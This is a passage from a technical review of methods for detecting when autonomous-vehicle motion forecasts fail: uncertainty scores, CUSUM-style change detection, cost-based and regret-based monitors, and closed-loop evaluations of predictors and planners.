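| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Density of internal features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Average confidence of the paths | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Predictor's own stated spread | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Learned error estimate | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Perfect ranking by error | – | 0.190 |

The score that best recognises shifted scenes is one of the worst for finding bad forecasts. Ranking forecasts by the learned error estimate achieves 88% of the possible improvement over a random order, but the estimate barely separates scenes in Moscow from scenes in Ann Arbor.

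The shift explains little of the error. The weighted ADE was 1.03 m on familiar scenes and 1.23 m on shifted ones, a difference of about 20%, while errors within each group vary much more. From these averages, about a fifth of the forecasts must have come from shifted scenes. A detector that ranked every shifted scene above every familiar one, but ordered scenes randomly within each group, would have an AUROC of 100%. Its area under the error-retention curve would be about 0.52, barely better than the 0.536 of a random order. The feature density does better than this detector, so it must also respond to something that makes scenes difficult within the same city.

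De Vita and colleagues do not report an error-retention result for the gradient score, so it is unclear whether the score is good at finding bad forecasts.

The learned error estimate improved on a random ordering almost as much in the shifted scenes as in the familiar ones. This matches the 2021 result in which a classifier trained on familiar errors still worked at new roundabouts. But averaging errors in metres makes such scores look better than they are. A parked car is easier to predict than a fast one, so a score that mostly tracked speed would already rank many forecasts correctly. The waiting car is a harder case because it is stationary but could still produce an error of several metres.

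### Which uncertainty finds the mistakes?

Part of the difference comes from the two kinds of uncertainty. The study by Shao and colleagues, which earlier provided the results on ranking forecasts, separated them for an ensemble that predicts whether a vehicle will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. The measure is entropy, which is zero when one manoeuvre is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged forecast is the total uncertainty. The average of the individual networks' entropies represents the driver's unpredictability, and the remainder measures how much the networks disagree:

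disagreement = total uncertainty − average uncertainty of the networks

Suppose two networks each give the waiting car a 50% chance of turning. The total uncertainty is 0.69, and the disagreement is 0. If one network gives 99% and the other 1%, the averaged forecast is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 0.69. But each network's forecast is almost certain, with an entropy of 0.06, so the disagreement is 0.64.

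When Shao and colleagues moved the ensemble from its Chinese junction to new ones, disagreement rose in Bulgaria and more than doubled in the United States. As a sign that the place was new, it behaved as expected. As a way of finding wrong manoeuvres, however, it was the weakest of the ensemble's scores at all three junctions:

| Score | China (familiar) | Bulgaria | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
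| Total uncertainty | 91.1% | 91.4% | 79.2% |
| Average uncertainty of the networks | 90.3% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Disagreement | 86.4% | 86.3% | 75.2% |

These are AUROCs with wrongly predicted manoeuvres as the positive cases. Most mistakes apparently happened where the manoeuvre was hard for any network to predict, and disagreement between networks does not measure that kind of uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues found the same pattern in the weather-forecasting part of *Shifts*. Ensemble disagreement was much better than total uncertainty at recognising unfamiliar climates, but total uncertainty was better at finding large temperature errors.

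Disagreement between networks is more useful when it is measured on the paths they predict. The earlier score of 0.73 for ranking errors at the Chinese junction came from the spread between the five networks' paths. The spread between the paths for different manoeuvres scored 0.64, and uncertainty about which manoeuvre would occur scored only 0.46. Shao and colleagues suggest that scores based on paths do better partly because they reflect speed and acceleration, which are closely related to error size.

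An evidential version of the network detected wrong manoeuvre predictions about as well as the ensemble did (91.2%) and needed only one network. But it made more mistakes than the ensemble, so its forecasts were still less accurate after the uncertain ones were filtered out.

Wiederer and colleagues recommend using two scores, one to detect unfamiliar scenes and one to estimate likely prediction errors. A low error estimate is less reliable if the scene is unlike anything the estimator was trained on, and a high estimate matters even in a familiar scene. But they evaluated the scores separately and left open how a planner should act on them.

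## How quickly do accumulating prediction errors reveal a change?

The 5-step and 30-step checks from 2021 each compared a single forecast with its outcome, but several bad forecasts in quick succession are stronger evidence of a change than one. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics with roots in industrial quality control, provides rules for adding up this evidence as it arrives. The rules are designed to raise an alarm soon after a real change while keeping false alarms rare.

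Guo and colleagues applied these rules to motion forecasts. Their monitor tracks prediction errors instead of inputs, so it can also detect when people respond differently to a familiar scene. It needs only one number per step and no access to the network.

### Adding up the evidence

The main rule is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the prediction error at step t, f is the probability density of errors in familiar driving, and g is their density after the change. The total W starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. An error that is more likely under g than under f raises W, and one that is more likely under f lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long stretch of good forecasts could push W far below zero and delay the alarm after a change.

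As an invented example, suppose that errors average 1 metre before the change and 2 metres after it, and that both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 metre. (Real errors can't be negative, so this is only an approximation.) The logarithm then simplifies to e_t − 1.5. With a threshold of 3, six errors give the following totals:

| Step | Error | Added | Total W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
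| 1 | 0.9 m | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 m | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 m | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 m | +0.9 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 m | +1.3 | 3.3 (alarm) |

The good forecast at step 3 cancels the evidence from step 2. The next three errors are all large, and the third triggers the alarm.

### How the delay depends on the size of the change

After the change, each error adds a certain amount to the total on average. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the new and old error distributions, and it is 0.5 in the example. The more the distributions differ, the faster the total climbs. If a is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate per step, a threshold of |log a| keeps the monitor within that limit, and the delay is roughly

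delay ≈ |log a| / D

No other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay at the same false-alarm rate, as long as f and g are known and successive errors are independent.

For a predictor called FQA on the ApolloScape dataset, Guo and colleagues report a divergence of 0.2026. With a = 0.001, |log a| is 6.91, and the delay is about 34 steps. They do not state the sampling rate, so this could be 3.4 seconds at ten steps a second or 17 seconds at two. The formula also becomes accurate only as a approaches zero, so 34 is a rough guide. A larger doubt is that another table in the same paper gives a divergence of 1.01 for the same predictor, dataset and error measure, which would make the delay only 7 steps.

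Because the delay depends on the logarithm of a, reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay. At ten steps a second, a = 0.001 allows a false alarm every 100 seconds, which is far too often. Reducing that to one every ten hours, or 360 times fewer, would raise the delay at a divergence of 0.2026 only from 34 to 63 steps.

The same arithmetic applies to the town where six in ten waiting drivers turn immediately, instead of one in ten. Suppose an immediate turn always produces a large error and a wait always produces a small one, and count each driver as one step. Each immediate turn adds log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the total, and each wait subtracts 0.81. At a threshold of 6.91, four immediate turns in a row would raise an alarm, and the formula gives an average delay of about nine drivers. The car could therefore detect the difference, but only after mispredicting several drivers.

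Errors in consecutive forecasts are unlikely to be independent. If each forecast covers 12 steps, the next one covers 11 of the same steps, so their errors will usually be similar. Twelve large errors in a row may reflect a single unexpected manoeuvre. A monitor that counts them as twelve independent pieces of evidence will raise false alarms more often than its theoretical rate.

### When the new errors are not known in advance

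A developer can estimate f from ordinary recordings, but g describes errors that may not have happened yet. Guo and colleagues therefore tested CUSUM with different amounts of knowledge. In the best case, they fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the old errors and another to the new ones. In the other versions, they replaced one or both mixtures with a single bell curve that had the right mean and variance. They compared these with two standard tests, after setting all five to the same average time between false alarms. The delays below are for GRIP++, another predictor, on ApolloScape:

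| Method | Average delay |
| --- | --- |
| CUSUM, both distributions known | 3 steps |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance of new errors known | 5 steps |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance of both known | 8 steps |
| Latest error compared with recent average | 15 steps |
| Chi-square test | 50 steps |

The 3-step result is optimistic because the researchers fitted g to errors from the same artificial change used in the test. A car would rarely have a g that matched the change it encountered so closely. In one illustrative run with the same predictor and dataset, the alarm came 14 steps after the change.

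An approximate g still works if the total falls on average before the change and rises on average after it. The average rise per step is D minus the divergence between the true distribution of new errors and the approximation. For FQA on ApolloScape, that is 0.2026 − 0.0405 = 0.162, so the delay would grow from 34 steps to about 43. If the distribution of old errors is also approximated, the total can fall very slowly before the change. In the same example, it falls by only 0.046 per step in familiar driving, and the simple link between the threshold and the false-alarm rate no longer holds.

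If nothing is known about the new errors, the monitor can model them as the old errors shifted upwards by a fixed amount κ, using f(e − κ) in place of g. Guo and colleagues prove that this rule is asymptotically the best worst-case choice if the true shift is at least κ. In their example with a true shift of 2.5, a monitor with κ = 1 detected the change, but monitors with κ = 5 and κ = 10 did not.

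For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true shift is η and the monitor is set for a shift of κ, each new error adds an average of κη − κ²/2 to the running total. For η = 2.5, that is 2 when κ = 1, zero when κ = 5, and −25 when κ = 10. A monitor set for a huge change therefore counts a moderate one as evidence that nothing has happened. Assuming too small a shift slows detection somewhat, since the ideal κ of 2.5 would add 3.1 per step, but it is safer than assuming too large a shift.

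### Difficult traffic can look like a change

Even in familiar driving, prediction errors fall into low and high groups, and they may stay in one group for a while, for example during a quiet stretch of motorway. A monitor with a single threshold may then raise an alarm at every busy junction, or react slowly everywhere if the threshold is high enough to prevent those alarms.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Dynamic Aware*, gave each mode its own total and its own threshold. At each step, their monitor does the following:

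1. It uses the latest error to estimate whether the car is in the low-error or the high-error mode.
2. It compares the density of that error under g with its density in the estimated mode, instead of with its density over all familiar driving.
3. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the recent spread of errors in that mode.
4. It updates the total for that mode and compares it with a threshold that also adapts to the spread.

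Compared with a single threshold, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.934 for GRIP++ and from 0.889 to 0.948 for FQA. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, was much lower, averaging about 0.11 for GRIP++ and 0.19 for FQA across thresholds. A score that did no better than guessing reached less than 0.01 for GRIP++, so changed cases were evidently rare in the test, as they would be on the road. Most alarms can therefore be false even when the AUROC is high.

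It's less clear how much faster the method is. In one version of the paper, a table shows delays 34% to 38% shorter in artificial sequences with four patterns of switching between modes, but the accompanying text gives reductions of 10% to 87% for the same patterns. The method still needs g as an input, and the paper does not prove that CUSUM remains optimal after the changes made to it.

Because the second step allows for large errors in difficult traffic, the monitor also misses an increase in how often traffic is difficult. In the town with impatient drivers, individual errors are no larger than before, but large ones are more common. Suppose that every early turn falls in the high-error mode. The density of its error under g is 0.6 times its density in that mode, so the turn adds log 0.6 = −0.51 to the total. A wait adds log 0.4 = −0.92. Both are negative, so the total never rises, although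 ordinary CUSUM would detect the change after about nine drivers.

### Comparing blocks of errors

DC-MMD, a 2026 method by Guo and Su, can in principle detect such an increase and does not require g. It assumes errors come from a hidden Markov model, in which the car switches between an unobserved low-error mode and high-error mode with fixed probabilities. A change can affect the size of the errors within a mode, the switching between modes, or both.

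The method examines pairs of consecutive errors to detect changes in switching. Suppose that one sequence alternates between low and high errors, while another has long runs of each. Half the errors in each sequence are high, so a monitor that considers one error at a time can't distinguish them. The pairs differ because the first sequence never has two high errors in a row. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022), which introduced the underlying test, uses pairs for this reason.

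DC-MMD collects errors in blocks of 50, which give 49 pairs each, and compares every block with reference pairs from familiar driving. The comparison uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. The distance D between the block and the reference is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D² = (average k within the block) + (average k within the reference) − 2 × (average k between them)

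If the block and the reference have the same distribution, the terms cancel and D is zero. If each consists of nearly identical pairs but the two groups are far apart, D² approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The monitor then accumulates the distances almost as CUSUM does:

W = max(0, W + D − ζ)

The offset ζ accounts for even ordinary blocks never matching the reference exactly. Guo and Su set it to 0.05, the average distance for familiar blocks. At that value, increases and decreases in the total balance, so the total does not tend to fall in normal driving, although Guo and Su state that it does. The false-alarm guarantee would apply only with a slightly larger offset.

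The table gives the AUROC for detecting the change, followed by the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

| Method | Highway (NGSIM) | Mixed urban (nuScenes) | Dense urban (ApolloScape) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score that judges each step separately | 0.74, 57% | 0.69, 65% | 0.62, 73% |
| CUSUM with one mixture | 0.85, 41% | 0.79, 48% | 0.73, 56% |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.88, 36% | 0.82, 43% | 0.77, 51% |
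| DC-MMD | 0.93, 24% | 0.89, 31% | 0.84, 39% |

Adding up evidence clearly helped, and DC-MMD did best on every dataset. But its false-positive rates of 24% to 39% are too high for a car that brakes or calls for help at every alarm. If these rates apply to separate five-second blocks, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 21 seconds on the highway and every 13 seconds in dense traffic. The paper doesn't define what counts as one case, so the real frequency could be quite different. All the methods did worst in the city, where difficult interactions are most common.

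The similarity function also limits how much one very large error can contribute. When Guo and Su replaced the bell-shaped errors with distributions that produce more extreme values, the delay of DC-MMD rose by 17% to 18%, compared with 38% to 52% for CUSUM based on a single bell curve. But in a test where nothing was known about the new errors, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps to detect the change, and the much simpler rule with an assumed shift took 16.4. The table omits this rule, so we can't tell how much of DC-MMD's advantage would remain if it were included.

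### The changes were designed to increase the error

All these tests depend on how the researchers produced the change. They used a method from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether a hostile driver could cause wrong forecasts. The method searches for small alterations to a vehicle's past path that make the forecast as wrong as possible. It raised prediction error by more than 150% across three predictors and three datasets.

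For DC-MMD, Guo and Su moved each past position by at most 1 metre. They also kept speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in the training data. The positions moved by only 0.5 metres on average, but the mean ADE rose by about 148%, from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. The increase was between 142% and 153% for both predictors on all three datasets. The prediction errors grew because the inputs changed, while the recorded human response stayed the same.

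The earlier paper by Guo and colleagues, which altered only one past position, also reports an average increase of about 149%, but the six results in its table average 93% and range from 35% to 165%. Delays from the two papers aren't directly comparable because, before any alteration, GRIP++ has an ADE on nuScenes of 5.82 m in the earlier paper and 1.12 m in the later one.

When a test alters a car's recorded past, the recorded future may also no longer fit. If the altered path drifts towards the next lane, a real driver who moved that way might well change lanes. The test would still count a forecast of a lane change as an error, because the recorded driver stayed in lane. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for this, because their alterations can commit a vehicle to a different manoeuvre from the original.

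The size of the increase matters even more for detection delay. On the Shifts dataset, new cities and weather raised the weighted ADE by only about 20%. For bell curves with the same spread, the divergence grows with the square of the shift. From the same starting error, a 20% increase therefore provides about 1/55 as much evidence per step as a 148% increase ((148/20)² ≈ 55). A delay of 10 steps would become 550, or almost a minute at ten steps a second. Real errors don't follow such simple curves, but published delays for large artificial changes are probably a poor guide to delays for modest natural ones.

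### The wait before an error is known

A car can calculate the ADE of a forecast only after the whole forecast period has passed. Guo and colleagues use forecast periods of 6 steps on ApolloScape, 12 on nuScenes and 25 on NGSIM. On nuScenes, for example, the car cannot calculate the ADE of a forecast made at step 100 until step 112.

The reported delays appear to leave out this wait. Guo and Su define the error at step t as the average over the positions from t + 1 to t + L, where L is the forecast length, but their algorithm receives that error at step t and counts the delay from there. They mention that the true paths are revealed over time, but they do not add L to the delay. If this reading is right, the best CUSUM result on ApolloScape comes 9 steps after the change, which is the reported delay of 3 steps plus the forecast length of 6. A 17.5-step delay on nuScenes would become 29.5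 steps.

The wait in seconds depends on the sampling rate. A twelve-step wait lasts 1.2 seconds at ten steps per second and 6 seconds at two steps per second. In the Tempe crash, only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact.

The full wait applies to the changes in these tests because they affect only forecasts made after the inputs are altered. If people start to behave differently, some evidence is available sooner, because forecasts made before the change already extend past it and start to go wrong immediately. A monitor could use this evidence by comparing each new position with all the earlier forecasts for that moment, instead of waiting to measure the error over a whole forecast. The first comparisons would give weak evidence, as they did for the 5-step check, but the evidence would grow with each step.

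### How can a 50-step block give a 17.5-step delay?

Guo and Su report an average delay of 17.5 steps for DC-MMD. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block (about five seconds at ten steps a second). If the change comes at a random point in a block, even a monitor that raised an alarm at the end of every block would take about 25 steps on average. The delay measure is supposed to describe the worst case, in which the change comes at the start of a block and the wait is about 50 steps.

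A note in the paper mentions sliding windows, which replace the oldest error with the newest at every step. Such a monitor could raise an alarm at any time, so a delay of 17.5 steps would be possible. However, the guarantees are for separate blocks and don't obviously cover overlapping ones. In its general form, the guaranteed limit on the delay is always longer than one block, so with blocks of 50 it does not guarantee an alarm within five seconds.

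The false-alarm times are equally unclear. Guo and Su measured the 17.5-step delay at a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2", without a unit. This can't mean two steps if the monitor can raise an alarm only every 50 steps. It might mean two blocks, or it might be the base-10 logarithm of the number of steps. Either would mean a false alarm every 100 steps, or ten seconds, on average. But the test with unknown new errors uses a value of 1. If that means one block, the monitor raises an alarm at the first opportunity every time, and if it is a logarithm, the mean time to false alarm is ten steps, which is shorter than the 16.7 steps the monitor needs to detect a real change. The comparison between methods may still be fair, but until the unit is known, an engineer can't use the delays to judge how the monitor would perform at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

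The experiments track errors for one target at a time, but a real car would also have to monitor the others around it, and a good forecast for one vehicle is little evidence of a good forecast for the cyclist next to it. Twenty separate monitors would raise about twenty times as many false alarms. Restoring the original rate would require raising the threshold by log 20 ≈ 3, which adds about 15 steps to the detection delay at a divergence of 0.2026. Pooling the errors of all twenty would provide evidence faster when a change affects everyone, as snow does, but would make it easy to miss one badly predicted driver when the other forecasts are good.

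## Which prediction errors endanger the car's plan?

A monitor that adds up displacement errors gives a one-metre error the same weight in every direction. Suppose the software predicts that a car will stay in the next lane, but three seconds later the car is 3.5 metres to one side, about the width of a lane. The ego vehicle needs a new plan if the car has moved into its lane, but has more room than before if the car has moved the other way. To capture this difference, Farid and colleagues built a detector that compares the planner's costs instead of positions.

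### Did the outcome cost more than the forecast?

The detector runs alongside the planner:

1. The software draws M possible futures for each road user from the predictor and computes the planner's cost in each one, for every step of the forecast.
2. It sorts the M costs for each step from lowest to highest.
3. As each step arrives, it computes the cost again from where everyone actually is.
4. It raises an alarm if this observed cost is at least as high as all but the n highest predicted costs.

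For example, suppose five sampled futures have costs of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 6, and the observed cost is 4. Only one sample has a higher cost than the observed one, so there is an alarm with n = 1 but not with n = 0.

If another car turns away, the plan's cost falls and the check gives no warning. A dangerous turn also triggers no warning if it appeared in many of the samples, because the planner had already taken it into account. The check adds less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner needs the samples and their costs anyway.

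### What the error bounds guarantee

Farid and colleagues count a forecast as failed if the observed cost falls in the most expensive share p of the predicted cost distribution, such as the top 5%. The detector has only M samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top 5% begins. If X is the number of samples that land in the top share, the error rates have these limits:

false-positive rate ≤ P(X ≤ n)

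false-negative rate ≤ P(X > n)

where P(X ≤ n) = Σ (M choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M − i), summed from i = 0 to n.

With M = 59, n = 0 and p = 0.05, a false alarm means that the observed cost was at least as high as all 59 samples but not in the top 5%, so none of the samples was in the top 5% either. Each sample has a 0.95 probability of falling outside the top 5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%. A missed failure requires at least one sample in the top 5%, which has a probability of 95.15%.

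The two bounds always add up to 100%, because either at most n samples land in the top share or more than n do. Raising n therefore lowers one bound by as much as it raises the other. At n = 6, for example, the false-positive bound is 97.3% and the false-negative bound is 2.7%.

Measured rates can be much better than the bounds because each bound is calculated for the hardest case, where the observed cost is right at the edge of the top 5%. If 0.1% of the predicted distribution has a higher cost than what happened, the detector with n = 0 misses the failure 5.7% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁹).

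The bounds account for bad luck in sampling, and a "failure" in this sense need not be dangerous. Even a perfect predictor would set off alarms, because the observed cost would be one more draw from the predicted distribution and would be the highest of the 60 about once in 60 checks. The detector checks every road user at every step, so these alarms could be frequent. Farid and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-cost outcomes before raising an alarm, which would reduce the number of alarms but delay them.

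### Results in simulation and on human driving

The main test ran the predictor Trajectron++ in 260 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, in which other vehicles could react to the ego vehicle. The researchers looked at plots of predicted and actual paths for 2,568 prediction horizons and labelled 3.5% of the horizons as failures that mattered to the plan. They labelled them without using the costs, so the labels did not favour their own method. The table gives each detector's AUROC and its error rates at its best threshold.

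| Detector | AUROC | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost quantile (Farid and colleagues) | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial test for worsening costs | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform test for worsening costs | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Short time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability (collision possible if the other driver is hostile) | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
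| Low likelihood of the actual motion | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood test, which checks only whether the forecast was wrong, did by far the worst. All three methods that track the planner's cost scored above 0.9, so most of the gain seems to come from using the cost at all, and less from the quantile rule. A plain time-to-collision alarm, which needs no forecast, reached 0.864, so part of the task was just noticing danger.

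Even at the best threshold, about 70% of the alarms would be false, and that share would be higher if failures were rarer. The researchers chose each detector's best threshold on the test data, so the rates are somewhat optimistic.

A version calibrated without data relied on the bound to keep false negatives below 5%, but it missed 13.9% of the labelled failures. The bound applies to the top 5% of predicted costs, but the people labelling the plots counted more outcomes as failures, and the best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%. This may be because planners rely on likely outcomes. If the predictor gives the waiting car a 10% chance of turning and the car turns, the outcome isn't in the top 5%, but a plan that relied on the car waiting is still at risk.

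Farid and colleagues also ran the detectors on 3,890 horizons of ordinary human driving without collisions. The likelihood test flagged 58.5% of them, while two versions of the cost-quantile detector flagged 5.4% and 6.4%. In one of the flagged scenes, the predictor predicted that a pedestrian at a crosswalk would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car. The reachability method did not flag that scene. Nobody labelled the data, so the percentages are only alarm rates, and the likelihood test might have flagged far fewer cases with a stricter threshold.

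### Regret: what the car should have done

A detector that reacts only to unexpectedly high costs will tend to miss errors that make the car too cautious. In the Las Vegas crash, the robotaxi swerved to avoid a car that stopped instead of entering the robotaxi's lane. The stop probably led to a lower cost than predicted at first, so such a detector might not have reacted until the vehicles were close.

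Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use regret instead, which is how much better the car could have done in hindsight. They take what other people actually did, compute the planner's reward R for every candidate plan a, and convert the rewards into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(a′))

regret = highest P(a) − P(plan the car carried out)

Suppose the waiting car has turned, and slowing down would have earned a reward of −2, while holding speed earned −4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.88 for slowing down and 0.12 for holding speed, so a car that held speed has a regret of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A wrong forecast that left the best plan unchanged has a regret of zero, however large its displacement error.

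The conversion to probabilities is meant to make different scenes comparable. In one simulated scene, the predictor forecast that a stopped truck would drive off, and the ego vehicle changed lanes and collided. In another, the ego vehicle swerved hard to avoid traffic at a junction. The plain difference in reward was almost the same in both scenes (11.4 and 11.7), but the regret was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

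However, the result depends on which plans are on the list. If the example had ten nearly identical ways of slowing down instead of one, each would have a probability of about 0.10 and holding speed would have 0.01. Regret would fall to 0.09, although the mistake would be the same. The calculation also assumes that other people would have acted the same way whatever the ego vehicle did, which is doubtful when they are interacting with it.

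The researchers ranked 96 simulated 20-second scenes by regret and selected the top 20. Only 35% of these were also among the 20 scenes with the highest average displacement error (ADE). In one scene selected for its ADE, most of the error came from repeated predictions that a distant vehicle would change lanes. The conversion to probabilities mattered less, since the plain reward difference selected 95% of the same scenes as regret.

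Farid and colleagues' detector flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the predicted costs were wrong everywhere. The number of checks may also have contributed, because even with perfect forecasts, 200 independent checks that each had a 1-in-60 chance of an alarm would produce at least one alarm 97% of the time.

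Regret also works for planners without a reward function if the software can estimate how probable each plan is. In a demonstration with a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian, regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast led to a collision, 0.053 when a wrong forecast made no difference, and 0.078 when the forecast was right.

Because regret needs to know what happened next, it can't warn a moving car. Its main use so far is to choose training data. Nakamura and colleagues retrained part of the predictor on different selections from 76 of the scenes and tested it on three held-out scenes with high regret:

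| Scenes used for retraining | ADE | Collision cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.639 m | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 m | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 m | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 m | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 0.326 m | 1.2 |

Retraining on all 76 scenes instead of the 20 with the highest regret reduced ADE by only 2%, but it reduced the collision cost by more than two thirds. This gap is striking, although there were only three test scenes.

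### Does a lower displacement error improve driving?

Larger studies have tested this in closed loop, where the simulated car acts on its forecasts and its actions affect what happens next. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, combined eight predictors with two planners in simulated city traffic and scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort. A predictor's ADE on recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score for either planner.

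ADE measured during the simulated drives correlated much better with driving performance than ADE measured on recorded data. Unlike recorded drivers, simulated ones can react to the ego vehicle, so each predictor somewhat changes the traffic it has to forecast. Some of the correlation may arise because good driving lowers ADE, since a car that drives well probably gets into fewer situations that are hard to predict.

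Computing time also mattered. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, a constant-velocity predictor that took 1 millisecond scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network that took 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. With 30 times as much computing time, the scores rose to 0.761 and 0.742.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner that uses only the most likely path with one that prepares for several, on 50 interactive scenes selected from nuPlan. The table gives the minADE during the drives, each planner's collision rate, and its overall driving score, where 1 is best.

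| Predictor | minADE | One-path planner | Several-path planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12%, 0.746 | 2%, 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14%, 0.654 | 6%, 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12%, 0.697 | 8%, 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini (86% smaller) | 0.98 m | 16%, 0.697 | 2%, 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14%, 0.585 | 8%, 0.790 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 18%, 0.697 | 4%, 0.748 |

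Differences of a few centimetres in the neural networks' accuracy did not determine how well the car drove. MTR-Mini was less accurate than Wayformer and MTR but had the best score of the three with the several-path planner. Large errors did affect that planner's driving. It did best with the perfect forecast and worst with the simple motion rules, and Bouzidi and colleagues found that its driving worsened little until the error reached about 1.3 metres.

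The choice of planner affected the score at least as much as the choice of predictor. With a perfect forecast, the one-path planner scored 0.746, about the same as the several-path planner using simple motion rules (0.748). The one-path planner also did badly with Autobot, whose forecasts changed the most from moment to moment, perhaps because the planner had to keep revising its path. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such changes and driving quality, so their effect may also depend on the planner.

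The collision rates are less informative than the scores. Each collision adds 2 percentage points, so rates of 2% and 8% are one and four collisions. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for the ego vehicle, which may explain some of the collisions that occurred even with a perfect forecast.

Displacement error can be misleading in the same way when it measures the ego vehicle's planned path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's plans were closer to the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 m) than in completed runs (2.0 m). Smoothing the plans changed their average displacement error (ADE) by 3 cm but raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6.

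### An alarm before the cost rises

The cost-quantile detector can't raise an alarm until the observed cost rises. This may happen before the displacement error becomes large, because the planner's time-to-collision term projects each vehicle's current speed and heading. When the waiting car has pulled forward 25 centimetres, which was too little for the 5-step check, it is already travelling at 1 m/s. If it started 3 metres from the ego vehicle's path, it would reach that path in less than three more seconds at that speed. An earlier alarm helps only if the measured speed is accurate and the ego vehicle still has time to brake.

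*RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating robot monitors by restoring the situation at the moment of an alarm and simulating what each available intervention could still have achieved. The tests of the cost-quantile detector lack this step, so its AUROC does not measure how many collisions its alarms could have prevented.

A monitor can warn earlier if it judges the plan before the car carries it out. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores to do this. One measures how unusual the scene is, based on the density of the planner's internal features. The other estimates whether the planned path will cause a collision or take the car off the road. The second score can be trained without recorded crashes, because the software covers the car's outline with circles and checks how close they come to obstacles and road edges along the planned path.

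The tests used four learned planners on nuPlan, with other vehicles reacting to the ego vehicle. On average, the AUROC for collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault was 75.7%, compared with 65.7% for a score based only on the planner's confidence. For leaving the road, the figures were 79.5% and 67.1%. Catching 95% of the collisions would mean flagging 58% of the runs without one, far too many for an alarm that makes the car brake.

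Wang and colleagues also report that the two scores together found 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, but they give no false-positive rate for the combination. They counted every rare type of scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drove through it without a violation. Familiar scenes in which the car committed a violation contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points, so we can learn little from this result about the errors that an alarm for unfamiliar scenes would miss.

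REDOUBT evaluates the whole plan, so it may also catch planning mistakes made with a correct forecast. But an alarm does not indicate whether the car should stop relying on its predictor.

### Errors that the cost leaves out

Farid and colleagues' detector computes the observed cost from the positions that the car's perception software reports. If perception misses a pedestrian completely, that person adds nothing to either the predicted or the observed cost. The detector also assumes that the car roughly follows the plan used to compute the predicted costs. If the car brakes for another reason, the observed cost may never reflect a bad forecast.

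Which errors endanger the plan also depends on the planner's cost function. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) argues that a metric should separate harmless errors from catastrophic ones without relying on a specific planner, which makes sense for comparing predictors across companies. But a monitor inside one car needs to account for that car's planner, because the results of Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the same error can matter to one planner and not to another. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the monitor's alarm whenever they change the planner's weights.

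Adding several penalties together can also hide a problem. Suppose the forecast implied a collision penalty of 1 and a comfort penalty of 3, but the observed penalties are 3 and 1. The total is 4 both times, so the detector registers no change, even though the car is closer to a collision. Checking the collision penalty separately would reveal the change, but each additional check can add false alarms.

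## How can a planner rely less on a prediction it does not trust?

After an alarm, the planner can switch to a planning-based predictor, as in the 2021 comparison. But switching drops the original forecast completely, even though evidence against a forecast usually builds up gradually. The planner can instead keep the forecast and allow for larger errors in it. If that leaves no acceptable path, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

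### Losing confidence gradually

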